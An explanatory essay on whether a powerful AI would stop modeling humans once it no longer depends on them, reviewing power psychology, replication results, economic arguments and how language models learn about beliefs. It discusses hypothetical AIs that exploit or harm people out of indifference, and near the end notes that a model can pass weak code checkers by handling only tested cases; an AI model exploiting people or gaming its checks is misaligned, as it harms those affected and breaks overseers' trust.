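# Would a powerful AI stop modeling humans once it no longer needed them?

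## What is the argument, and what exactly might degrade?

An AI system that works among people has to predict them. A writing assistant guesses what its user meant by a vague request, and a self-driving car estimates whether the pedestrian at the curb has noticed it. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have long disputed whether a system much more powerful than people would go on cooperating with them. Part of that dispute is about whether such a system would keep an accurate picture of human beings once it no longer needed anything from them.

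The worry rests on an analogy with human hierarchies. Subordinates tend to study their bosses more closely than bosses study their subordinates, and some psychologists have found in experiments that powerful people pay less attention to how others see things. An AI that pays attention to people because it depends on them might likewise stop once it no longer needed them.

### What it takes to model a person

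Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from them. The usual illustration is a children's test called the Sally-Anne task. Gurney (2026) describes it in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* before asking when a machine should use such reasoning at all. In the test, a child watches a story with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and while she is away Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally can't know that the marble was moved. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of the place Sally thinks it is.

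Perspective-taking means working out how a situation looks to someone else, such as what Sally can see from the doorway or how a bill reads to a customer. It is something a person does on a particular occasion, and someone with a good theory of mind may not bother to do it. Gurney makes a similar distinction, using "theory of mind" for the ability and "mentalizing" for the act.

Neither is easy to infer from behavior. Gurney notes that three-year-olds did much better on the Sally-Anne task when researchers removed the influence of what the children themselves knew, so a child who answers wrongly may still have the ability. Success can also mislead. In one well-known task, people respond faster when a figure on the screen shares their view of the scene. Psychologists long took this as a sign of automatic perspective-taking, but other researchers found the same speed-up when they replaced the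 figure with an arrow. An AI might similarly seem to understand its users while following some simpler cue.

The argument also needs the idea of instrumental dependence, the degree to which an agent's success at its other goals depends on what people do. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that is far more capable than any human, gives human welfare no weight, and wants only to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. The best outcome for the AI is to steal without being punished, the next best is to buy, and the worst is to steal and be punished. Its best choice therefore depends on whether people would punish a theft, which they will do if punishing it is less bad for them than accepting the loss. So even an AI that cares nothing for people has good reason to find out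 how they compare those two options.

### The argument in five steps

With those terms in hand, the argument runs:

1. An AI models humans largely because its success depends on them.
2. Modeling humans has a cost, in computation, attention and data-gathering.
3. Enough power ends the dependence.
4. So the AI's effort at modeling humans lapses.
5. An agent that no longer models people treats them worse.

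Writers seldom state the whole argument in one place. Its parts come from the psychology of power and from the long-running debate over whether AIs would find it worthwhile to cooperate with humans.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern connected the two in *Notes on the Psychology of Power* (2012), a survey of the psychology for the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey describes the powerful as fast, abstract planners who pursue a single objective, ignore context, stereotype the people under them, break social norms and excuse in themselves what they condemn in others. It includes reports that powerful people fail to take another's perspective and disregard other people's suffering. Gwern also found that powerful people can help a group coordinate, and that their distance from detail sometimes improves a decision.

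Gwern warned that the studies mostly used small samples from Western universities, and that the "power" in them was often a minor laboratory role or just a reminder of having once been in charge. Gwern also advised readers to check anything connected with Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had fabricated data.

When a reader asked why the institute wanted such a survey, Gwern answered that it seemed relevant to what powerful "uploads" (human minds copied into computers), or simply future humans, might do. Human psychology is a fairly direct guide to how such minds would behave. Another commenter extended the point to AI, in reply to the game-theoretic argument that AIs will want to cooperate with us because cooperation benefits them most. The commenter said this holds only while nothing better is available, and that an agent in a strong enough position may do better by exploiting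 the weaker side. Human behavior can test this, because if exploitation benefits the strong, evolution should have shaped human brains to exploit others when they can.

That reply addresses cooperation, though, but not modeling. An exploiter can use a detailed model of the people it exploits, as any swindler does, so an AI could stop cooperating while still modeling people just as accurately. The five-step argument makes the further claim that power degrades the model itself. The evidence also has a gap, because a result about brains that evolved in small groups of rivals and allies does not automatically apply to a system with a different history.

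The premise that modeling humans takes a lot of computation has better support. Gurney describes theory-of-mind reasoning in machines as computationally demanding, frequently unnecessary and sometimes harmful to a system's goals. One of his examples is ASIST, a program of the US military research agency DARPA that built AI coaches with something like theory of mind to help search-and-rescue teams. The coaches made useful contributions, but the teams could excel at the tasks without much social interaction, so the coaches' social reasoning was largely redundant. Gurney also cites simulations in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable negotiations but hurt in simpler settings, where the insight didn't justify the computation.

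So a well-designed system would sometimes skip the modeling, which gives the fourth step much of the support it needs. But the four inputs to Gurney's model are the complexity of the conflict, how unequally the parties are informed, whether an analytical solution exists, and how sophisticated the agent is. Power is not among them, though it could enter through the stakes, which Gurney counts as part of complexity. If nothing people do can hurt or help the AI, predicting them matters little to it.

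Whether a powerful AI would stop needing humans is much more contested. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues bluntly that it would, because there is almost no problem that a superintelligence would solve better with human help. In chess, a human paired with a program beats a human alone but already loses to the program alone. Doctors who combine their judgment with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself.

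These examples concern human labor, but people can also matter to an AI because they own things it wants and may be able to punish it. Thompson considers what happens as people lose their protections one at a time. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, it limits what it takes because people can flee to a rival. If it has no rivals and people are trapped, a patient AI still gains from leaving them productive, because it can take more next year. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet, and people can push it into paying in advance by threatening to produce only enough to live on. On this account, the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

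In each of these cases, the AI still depends on human choices and so has some reason to predict them. But each case also assumes that people make something the AI cannot get more easily without them. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) doubted that assumption in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling machines with general abilities at or above the human level. They report the economist Robin Hanson's hope that law-abiding AIs would respect human property, so that humanity could live on its wealth as retired people do. They answer that AIs might have no reason to keep humans around once humans held negligible power. Arguments from the gains of trade, they add, assume that the AIs would lack the will or the opportunity to remove humans and trade with a better partner. They cite the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of horses in Britain, whose number peaked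 at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. The horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed.

The dispute about dependence is thus about whether human work and property would still have any value to a system that could replace both. If they would, the argument fails at its third step.

### Four things that could degrade

"Modeling would degrade" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. For example, an AI might run a cluster of data centers beside a small town and cool them with water from the reservoir that supplies the town. For some years it needs the town council's approval for its share of the water, and then it gains permanent control of the supply.

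The most drastic possibility is a loss of modeling capability, which is what a system could correctly infer about people's beliefs, wants and behavior if it tried. Suppose engineers retrain the AI heavily on pumps and cooling loads. Someone then gives it the council minutes and asks how residents will react to a rationing notice, given that most of them wrongly believe the reservoir is full. The AI makes the Sally-Anne mistake and answers as if they knew the true water level. No amount of extra time or data on the town would correct this.

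Modeling effort is the attention, computation and data-gathering that a system spends on predicting or understanding people. If only this effort declines, the AI can still answer the question about the rationing notice, but nobody asks and it has no use for the answer. It no longer reads the minutes or forecasts how much water households will want on a hot weekend. Strictly, the fourth step of the argument predicts only this kind of loss.

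The currency of the model is how well the system's picture of people matches people as they are now. It doesn't depend only on how much effort the AI puts into modeling. The AI may run elaborate forecasts every night and still get a town wrong because its data come from a survey taken before a dialysis clinic opened and two hundred families moved in. It could also neglect its model of a town where little changes for years and lose very little accuracy.

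Concern is the weight an agent's goals give to people's welfare, apart from their usefulness to the agent. Suppose the AI correctly predicts, to the hour, when the taps on the east side will run dry in August, and draws the water anyway because its goals give no weight to whether residents have water. Its model of the residents is excellent, though they might well say it had forgotten them. It may never have had any concern for them, and its need for the council's approval may have hidden this until that need ended.

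This last case is the easiest to mistake for the others, since all four can look like dry taps from the town. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI indifferent to humanity would still destroy it, because living things contain energy that the AI could put to other uses. That argument doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding anyone. A human parallel appears in Gwern's *Notes on Psychopathy* (2012), which cites a review concluding that some treatments for psychopaths had only made the patients more effective manipulators. Gurney makes accuracy, rather than behavior, the main outcome of his model because agents often act against what they know, so their behavior is a poor measure of how well they understand others.

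The distinctions also show that the argument is missing a link between its fourth and fifth steps. Lapsed effort hurts people indirectly, by letting the AI's picture of them go out of date so that it later acts on a mistake. For example, it schedules heavy pumping for an hour when, according to the old survey, nobody needs water, and the clinic loses pressure. How soon this happens depends on how fast the town changes and how much the AI's decisions affect it. Capability might be lost later or not at all, or it might be lost only in a successor, a new AI that the existing one or its developers train to replace it.

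Critics can make two main replies to the argument. One is that a learned ability persists even when it isn't needed, so a powerful AI could still model people whenever it had reason to. The other is that an accurate model of people restrains an agent only if the agent also cares about them, so how the AI treats people depends on whether it cares about them, not on whether it models them.

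## Do people model others less when they need them less?

Susan Fiske (1993), in *Controlling other people*, offered an influential explanation of why subordinates study their bosses more closely than their bosses study them. An employee whose boss decides her pay and hours has good reason to learn what he is like, because predicting him gives her a little more control over what happens to her. She forms a detailed picture of him as an individual. He looks at her less closely, so he is more likely to rely on a stereotype.

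Fiske gave three reasons why the powerful pay less attention to subordinates. They do not need to in order to control their own outcomes, they often cannot because too much else competes for their attention, and those with a strong need for dominance may not want to. Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, illustrate the competition for attention by noting that a boss probably has many employees, while each employee probably has only one boss.

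Only the first reason is about dependence, and the argument about AI depends on that reason. A manager who badly needs her staff can still be too busy to get to know them. The need for dominance may be more a trait of people who seek power than an effect of having it. So even solid evidence that bosses pay less attention would not show that they do so because they no longer need anyone.

### Separating control from dependence

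In *Power Can Bias Impression Processes*, Goodwin, Gubin, Fiske and colleagues (2000) tried to isolate that first reason by distinguishing control (what a person can do to others) from dependency (what others can do to that person). The two usually go together in an office, but an experimenter can vary them separately.

Their first experiment varied only how much control participants had. Overbeck and Park report that some participants had 30 percent of the say in hiring high-school interns and others had none. The researchers timed how long everyone spent reading the applicants' files, two of which contained details that fit a stereotype of Hispanic people. Participants with a say spent more time on the stereotypical details than those without. A second experiment gave no one control and found the same pattern in people with dominant personalities.

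The third experiment varied control and dependency separately. Powerful participants again paid more attention to details that fit the stereotype. Goodwin and colleagues attributed this to control and called it stereotyping "by design". The participants also paid less attention to details that contradicted the stereotype, which the researchers attributed to the lack of dependency and called stereotyping "by default".

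Of the experiments on power, this one comes closest to the claim at issue. People who didn't need the others spent less time reading the information that would have corrected a wrong impression. But they spent more time reading other information about the same people, so their total effort may not have fallen. Reading time is also a measure of effort, so it doesn't show how accurate their final impressions were.

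A fourth experiment came a little closer to measuring how participants pictured other people. Participants first rated how much they liked various college majors and personality traits, and later how much they would like particular people who had them. Powerless participants based their liking almost entirely on a person's traits, while powerful participants gave the major equal weight. The powerful were judging people partly by category, but liking someone because of their major doesn't mean being wrong about them.

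Few researchers have separated the two kinds of power as Goodwin and colleagues did. According to *Actor and partner power are distinct and have differential effects*, experimenters usually make a participant "low power" by putting someone else in charge, which both takes away the participant's own influence and exposes them to the other person's. Any resulting difference could come from either change.

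An exception is an experiment by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009), which compared influence over others with freedom from others' influence and reported that the two had opposite effects on stereotyping. Stapel fabricated data in other work, so an independent replication is especially valuable. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated the experiment with 295 participants instead of the original 113. People with influence over others again stereotyped less than people who were merely free of others' influence, as we would expect from Fiske's first reason. But the effects were much smaller than in the original, and neither group differed significantly from a control group.

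### Taking another person's view

Noticing facts about a person is different from working out how things look to them. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and colleagues, 2006) reports the best-known experiments on power and perspective-taking, with four experiments and a correlational study. To make them feel powerful, some participants were asked to write about a time when they had power over someone. Participants in the low-power groups wrote about a time when someone had power over them.

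In the first experiment, participants then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own point of view, which made it backward to anyone facing them, or to read correctly to an onlooker. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it from their own point of view. Nobody had asked participants to consider an onlooker, so the task measures whether people take another's view spontaneously rather than whether they are able to.

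The next two experiments, 2a and 2b, tested whether people allow for what others don't know. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) describes 2a in detail. Forty-two students imagined going with a colleague to a fancy restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The meal was bad, and the colleague wrote to the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." The students judged how the friend would take the message. Like Sally in the marble story, the friend lacks a fact that the participant has. The friend doesn't know the meal was bad, and so has no particular reason to suspect sarcasm.

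Students who had recalled being powerless averaged 4.84 on a scale where higher numbers meant that the friend would find the message more sincere, while students who had recalled having power averaged 3.74. The powerful group was more inclined to assume that the friend would recognize the joke. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations (Cohen's d, for which psychologists conventionally treat 0.8 as large). With only 42 people, however, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 1.41, so the data were compatible with anything from a trivial effect to a very large one. In Experiment 2b, powerful participants also made too little allowance for others' ignorance.

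In the last experiment, people who had recalled having power did worse than a control group on a standard test of recognizing emotions, according to *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2013). This is more direct evidence about accuracy than the letter E result, because the test has right answers and participants know to look for them. The control group matters because, when an experiment compares only high and low power, the difference may come from the powerless paying more attention than usual. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) found that many studies of power lack a control group, and that researchers usually attribute any difference to high power.

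If being under someone's power makes people pay more attention to others than they ordinarily would, then escaping that power would return their attention to its ordinary level. They would not necessarily stop noticing others.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Ebersole and colleagues repeated the restaurant experiment as part of a project that tested ten psychological effects at 20 North American universities and in an online sample. They asked the original researchers for materials and advice before they began. Among 2,969 participants, the average rating was 3.75 for those who had recalled having power and 3.80 for those who had recalled being powerless. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.10. Any effect of the essay on perspective-taking was at most a small fraction of the original estimate.

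Inattention probably doesn't explain the result, because the same students showed a large Stroop effect, meaning they were slower to name the color of a word when it spelled a different color, such as "red" printed in blue. A more promising defense is that the essay failed to make anyone feel powerful. Perhaps writing a few sentences about an old babysitting job in the middle of a half-hour battery of tasks changes very little. Ebersole and colleagues checked one version of this idea by asking whether the effect was larger among people who wrote longer essays, and it wasn't. If the defense is right anyway, it protects Fiske's theory from this result but also undermines the evidence for it, because all the experiments by Galinsky and colleagues described above used the same kind of essay.

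Many Labs 3 did not repeat the letter E task. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated it once in person with the original method and twice online with an adapted one, using an American and a British sample. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean that power made no difference, with a 95 percent interval from 0.55 to 1.33. That interval includes no effect as well as moderate effects in either direction, so the replications failed to confirm the original finding but are much weaker evidence against it than the restaurant result.

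FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Many Labs 3 as a failed replication and lists no other attempts. Experiment 2b and the emotion test therefore have no separate entries. Both are small studies, and the most similar study, which had about seventy times as many participants, found no effect.

### Power and the brain's response to movement

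News reports often cite a brain study to support the claim that power dulls empathy. *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014) measured motor resonance, in which some of the brain networks that are active when a person performs an action also become active when they watch someone else perform it. Participants wrote about having power over someone, about someone having power over them, or, in a neutral group, about the previous day. They then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball.

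While participants watched someone squeeze a ball, the researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement and makes a muscle twitch. A stronger twitch means that part of the brain was more excitable at that moment. If watching someone squeeze a ball primes the viewer's own squeezing movement, the twitch should get stronger. It increased less in people who had recalled having power than in people who had recalled being powerless.

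The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* presented this as evidence that feeling powerful can impede "the brain's empathic functioning." That conclusion goes well beyond the measurement. Bombari and colleagues distinguish mirroring, a largely automatic simulation of what another person is doing or feeling, from mentalizing, explicit reasoning about what that person knows and intends. Someone whose motor cortex responds little when they watch a person squeeze a ball may still know why that person is squeezing it. Bombari and colleagues also note that scientists still dispute whether humans have a mirror system like the one found in macaques.

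The experiment also relied on the essay method that had no detectable effect in Many Labs 3. According to The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people, study says* (2014), scientists recommended repeating the experiment with more participants. Inzlicht's interpretation in the same article is milder than the headline. He says everyone has the mental equipment for empathy, and whether they use it depends on motivation. On that interpretation, even a solid result would not show that people had lost the ability to empathize.

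### Are powerful people less accurate?

Accuracy is easier to score than attention, and researchers have tested it in many ways. Some ask participants to watch recorded conversations and rate what the speakers felt. Others put two people in a room, give one authority, and compare each person's guesses with the other's own account.

Bombari and colleagues tabulated experiments on how power affects people's accuracy in reading others, and the results conflict. In one experiment by Schmid Mast and others, participants who played a powerful role read videotaped interactions more accurately. Kunstman and Maner also found that power improved accuracy, in their case among people who met face to face. Boucher and colleagues found no difference. Gonzaga and colleagues found that power made women less accurate and had no significant effect on men.

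In another experiment, by Hall and colleagues, the people in charge were worse at reading their partners' nonverbal messages because the subordinates' messages were more ambiguous. Poor accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that powerful people pay less attention, since even a very attentive boss can misread an employee who hides her annoyance.

Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu combined many studies of rank and accuracy in a meta-analysis. Bombari and colleagues, citing a prepublication version, gave the average correlation as 0.07 in favor of the powerful, which would explain only about half of one percent of the variation in accuracy. According to *Power and Social Information Processing*, by Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, the final version found no overall difference in studies of inference (working out what someone feels or is like), but powerful people recalled more about others in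 studies of memory. It also found that people of higher social class made more accurate inferences.

In live interactions where researchers assigned the ranks, higher-ranked people made less accurate inferences, but problems of method, such as ambiguous subordinates, leave that result in doubt. The meta-analysis also counts quite different things as rank, from a personality trait to a job title to a role assigned for half an hour. Where the ranks are real, Schmid Mast and colleagues point out that people who read others well may be more likely to rise. A comparison of managers with their staff could therefore hide a modest loss of accuracy after promotion. Experiments that assign power at random avoid that problem, and they don't show a consistent loss either.

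A much larger meta-analysis seems at first to favor Fiske. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combines 1,712 results from 813 separate samples, with 269,534 participants in all, to test a theory that Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson published in 2003. The theory holds that power makes people pursue rewards more freely and worry less about threats, and it was well supported. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive feeling, more automatic thinking and less inhibited behavior. It was also associated, more weakly, with less attention to threats and less controlled thinking.

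The eight outcomes in that analysis do not include perspective-taking or accuracy about other people. The closest is controlled thinking, which is slow and deliberate. In an influential model of how people form impressions, stereotyping is automatic, while seeing someone as an individual takes controlled thinking. Direct tests of accuracy don't support the argument one could make from this model, that power should make people worse at understanding each other because it makes thought more automatic. Schmid Mast and colleagues conclude that powerful people do seem to stereotype more, yet are neither more nor less accurate overall.

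Both could hold, because a manager can have a prejudiced view of accountants in general and still notice that a particular accountant is upset. The tests of accuracy mostly measure how well people notice such things about individuals.

### What the powerful are trying to do

Experiments that vary the task give a better idea of when powerful people pay attention. Overbeck and Park doubted that people in charge could ignore their subordinates, since most have to know something about their staff to do their jobs. They ran three experiments in which University of Colorado students exchanged e-mails with people they believed were other participants, but the researchers had written all the replies in advance.

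In the first experiment, 82 students played either professors or students. The "professors" decided whether to grant requests, such as one for a meeting about a late paper. Their own outcomes didn't depend on the "students". Each of the 12 e-mails contained a fact relevant to the request (for example, the sender had left the assignment until the last minute) and an irrelevant one (for example, he had once played on the amateur golf circuit). Both roles got the same facts. Afterward, participants wrote down what they remembered and matched each fact to its sender.

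The professors remembered more than three times as many relevant facts as the students did, and were better at telling the four correspondents' personalities apart. If people stopped paying attention to others when they didn't depend on them, the professors should have done worse.

But undergraduates may have just found it more fun to play a professor, or the professors may have thought harder about each message because they had a decision to make. In the second experiment, Overbeck and Park changed the roles to judges and attorneys, which were new to everyone, and had the attorneys summarize every reply and plan what to do next. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment, but it was still there.

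The third experiment gave the judges something else to care about by also having them decide administrative questions about running the court, such as whether to hear family cases only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The attorneys read the same memos as the judges and summarized them, but did not have to decide anything.

| Experiment | Relevant facts recalled (powerful / powerless) | Relevant facts matched to sender (powerful / powerless) |
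|---|---|---|
| 1: professors and students | 5.76 / 1.59 of 12 | 8.48 / 4.68 of 12 |
| 2: judges and attorneys | 5.34 / 2.55 of 12 | 8.34 / 6.28 of 12 |
| 3: the same, with court business | 4.65 / 3.56 of 6 | 5.14 / 5.07 of 6 |

The judges still remembered more of what people had told them, but they were no longer better at remembering who had said it. Unlike the attorneys, they could not tell which of their correspondents were more alike.

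Overload alone doesn't seem to explain the change. In an additional study, Overbeck and Park had participants rehearse digits while they worked. The rehearsal used up attention but wasn't part of anyone's job, and the powerful participants kept nearly all their advantage. They lost it only when the competing work was their own responsibility. This corrects Fiske's second reason, because it suggests that a busy boss neglects people when the rest of her job seems to matter more, and not simply because she has too much to think about.

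The third experiment also shows that less effort can go with greater accuracy. Judges spent about 231 seconds on each e-mail and attorneys about 562, but the judges remembered more about the attorneys than the attorneys remembered about them. Part of the time gap may come from the design, since an attorney had to write a request and then read the answer. Still, someone who measured only time, as Goodwin and colleagues mostly did, would have concluded that the judges were neglecting the attorneys.

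These experiments don't show that attention is independent of need, however. The judges didn't need the attorneys in Fiske's sense, because no attorney could reward or punish them. But they had to answer people's requests, and they could hardly do that well without reading and understanding what those people wrote. A powerful person with no such task might behave quite differently. Overbeck and Park suggest that managers in a factory that treats workers as interchangeable will know their workers less well than managers in a law firm or a school will know theirs.

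A person's own goals can matter as much as the goals of their job. Psychologists have tested this with people in romantic relationships, who normally have strong reasons to understand each other. In one experiment, 70 Berkeley undergraduates recalled a time when they had a lot of power over their partner or when their partner had a lot over them. They then reported how much they were trying to take their partner's perspective. Power made no difference on average, but its effect depended on how grateful the students felt toward their partners, which the researchers used as a sign of focusing on others. Less grateful students reported less perspective-taking if they had recalled their own power rather than their partner's, while more grateful students reported slightly more.

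Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, and the students filled in the gratitude questionnaire after the essay, which might have influenced their answers. The researchers therefore ran three more studies in which they measured people's focus on themselves or others beforehand. In two of them, people recorded their power and perspective-taking every night for a week or two, and the pattern held. In the third, couples discussed a source of conflict with one partner in charge of the conversation. Being in charge made the more self-focused people less accurate about what their partners were thinking and feeling. The nightly records are reassuring because they do not depend on an essay about the past, although they rely on people's own reports of how hard they try to take others' perspectives.

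Schmid Mast and colleagues similarly distinguish people who understand power as a responsibility toward others from those who understand it as an opportunity for themselves, and suggest that the first group perceives others more accurately. The meta-analysis by Hall and her coauthors gives this some support. People whose dominance was empathic and responsible were more accurate, while those whose dominance was egoistic and aggressive tended to be less accurate, though not significantly. Both comparisons rely on existing personality differences, so they can't establish that a sense of responsibility makes people more accurate.

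Selfish motives can also lead powerful people to pay attention to others again. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite a study which found that people who hold power illegitimately, and so might lose it, are quicker to recognize anger in others than people whose power is legitimate. It is useful to notice anger in someone who could help remove you from power. This fits Fiske's first reason better than most of the evidence above does, because the power-holders' attention depends on what others can still do to them.

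### Lost ability or lost inclination?

None of this shows that power takes away the ability to understand people. The emotion test in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* comes closest, but the meta-analysis by Hall and her coauthors found that power made no overall difference to inference and that the powerful remembered more about others. Attention also returns quickly when power is insecure, which suggests that the ability was never lost.

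The evidence that people lose the inclination to model others is better but patchy. The claim that simply feeling powerful makes people stop considering how things look to others depends mainly on the letter E and restaurant message studies, and neither result held up when other researchers tried to repeat it. There is more support for a conditional claim, that people put their effort elsewhere when they have less use for understanding someone or care less about doing so. Goodwin and colleagues found that people ignore some corrective details about those they do not depend on, Overbeck and Park's judges shifted their attention to court business, and self-focused partners reported trying less to understand the other person when they had more power.

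In the terms used for AI, this is a change in modeling effort, and it was usually partial. Its effects on accuracy were small or hard to detect, perhaps because the experiments were so short. Most participants held power for about an hour over strangers who did not change during that time, so their picture of those strangers could not become outdated. A ruler who has not needed to listen to anyone for twenty years is in a different position, which no experiment has tested.

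## Why does an AI model humans in the first place?

The argument's first step is that an AI models people largely because its success depends on them. Fiske's employee studies her boss for the same reason. But the language models behind today's AI assistants learn most of what they know about people at a stage of training when no one they model can reward or punish them.

### How predicting text teaches a network about people

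Developers first train a neural network on a huge collection of text. The network reads the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network slightly to raise the probability it would give the token that did come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, so a probability of 80 percent gives a penalty of 0.32 bits, and 20 percent gives 2.32 bits. After a vast number of adjustments, the network has kept whatever internal computations lower the penalty. Researchers call the result a base model, which developers later turn into an assistant through further training called post-training.

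Grammar and general knowledge lower the penalty a great deal. Knowing something about the writer lowers it further, and *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces text. The network sees only the text, but the same beliefs and desires shape the whole document, so the network can use evidence about them in the first half to help predict the second. Suppose a passage begins with the claim that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, the network has to infer what else a person who believes that would believe, even though few other texts express such beliefs.

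Andreas tested this in a toy world where three types of author wrote an encyclopedia. The first type believed one set of statements, A, the second believed a different set, B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling the articles by author. Partway through an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. The network also used this information. When Andreas set its internal state to the average for articles by the first type of author, it produced statements from A 89 percent of the time.

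Andreas describes a similar result with real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its activity predicted whether a rating was favorable with 92 percent accuracy. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by setting that unit to a high or low value.

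Predicting text can also reward a network for tracking false beliefs, which are much more complex than an opinion about a pair of pants. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) give an example in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is out, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes home wanting to put out the wine, and the network has to predict the word that follows "goes to get the wine from the".

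The correct answer is "garage", because David doesn't know that Marta moved the wine to the fridge. A network that tracks only the wine's location will answer "fridge", which is the mistake children make in the Sally-Anne task. Counting words won't help, because the passage mentions each place twice, and choosing the place mentioned last won't help either, because the researchers varied the order across versions. In a matching story that differs only in what David saw, he is there when Marta moves the wine, so "fridge" is correct.

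If both stories are equally common, a network that can't tell them apart does best by giving each word a 50 percent probability, for a loss of one bit every time. If it tracks what David knows well enough to give the right word 80 percent, the loss falls to 0.32 bits. That is a small improvement on one word, but novels, news reports and court transcripts are full of people acting on mistaken beliefs.

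Real networks learn this only in part. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 such passages to 41 models whose weights are public. In 14 of them, the predictions shifted reliably with what the character had seen. The best models were right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for people and an average of 56.4 percent across all models. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in model size.

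Rivière and colleagues tested saved copies of models from different points in training. Models in the Pythia family, which had seen about a tenth as much text as the others, stayed at chance regardless of size. Two larger models from the Olmo 2 family improved late in training, and the largest generally learned where an object was before it learned where a character would think it was. But both models did better than chance on false beliefs only when the last sentence said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere. When it said that he went to get the wine, as in the example above, they did worse than chance.

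In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) found the same sensitivity to "thinks" across 17 models. They suggest that writers often use the word when the person is wrong, so models learn to treat it as a clue to a false belief. This would explain why the models also tended to attribute a false belief to characters who had watched the object being moved. If so, training on text taught the models a shortcut as well as some tracking of beliefs. These models are fairly small, though, and the researchers cite earlier work in which large commercial models matched adults on similar tests.

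Whatever its mixture of understanding and shortcuts, a language model learns about people because people wrote its training text and most of that text is about them. It does not learn about them because it needs them. David can't do anything to the network, and neither can whoever made him up. As Andreas points out, a language model's training does not involve acting in any environment or achieving any goal other than predicting the next word. So the first premise is mostly wrong about modeling capability, at least for systems built this way, and ending an AI's dependence on people would not remove the source of that capability.

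The premise could still be right about how much effort an AI puts into modeling humans. An agent built from a base model may have to decide whether to read a user's old messages before acting, whereas the base model itself doesn't decide how much attention to give David. Later stages of training, in which people do have some control over what happens to the system, could influence the agent's decision.

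### When people decide what counts as success

In one common kind of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this network a learned judge. The raters are a little like Fiske's boss, because their preferences determine which habits the assistant keeps. The assistant is more likely to please them if it can guess what a vague question meant, what the person already knows and what will irritate them.

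Kouwenhoven and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that post-training works like the social pressures on human conversation. People who coordinate well with others are rewarded, and those who don't may be excluded. Whether post-training makes models better at predicting people is a separate empirical question, since in principle it could teach them only to flatter.

Once an assistant is in use, its success depends more directly on people. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a dialogue, what the model faces next depends on how the human responds. An assistant booking a flight will fail if the traveler won't confirm the date. But users have less power over an assistant than a boss has over an employee. An annoyed traveler can end the chat but usually can't change the model unless the developer later trains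 it on the complaint.

In another kind of post-training, a program checks the answers, so the AI doesn't have to model a person. The program may run code to see whether it works, or compare a number with the correct one. Clay and colleagues used a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines. One line has 67 solutions and the other has 51, but both include (0, 0), so there are 117 different pairs. In the strict version of the task, the model scores 1 for answering 117 and 0 for anything else, so knowing what anyone believes or wants doesn't help it.

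A person wrote the coding problem and the program that checks the answer, and a model might gain from thinking about how that program works. If the program tests only a few cases, code that handles just those cases will pass. Training on such problems therefore gives a model some reason to study whatever scores its work, whether or not that is a person.

### Siding with the grader

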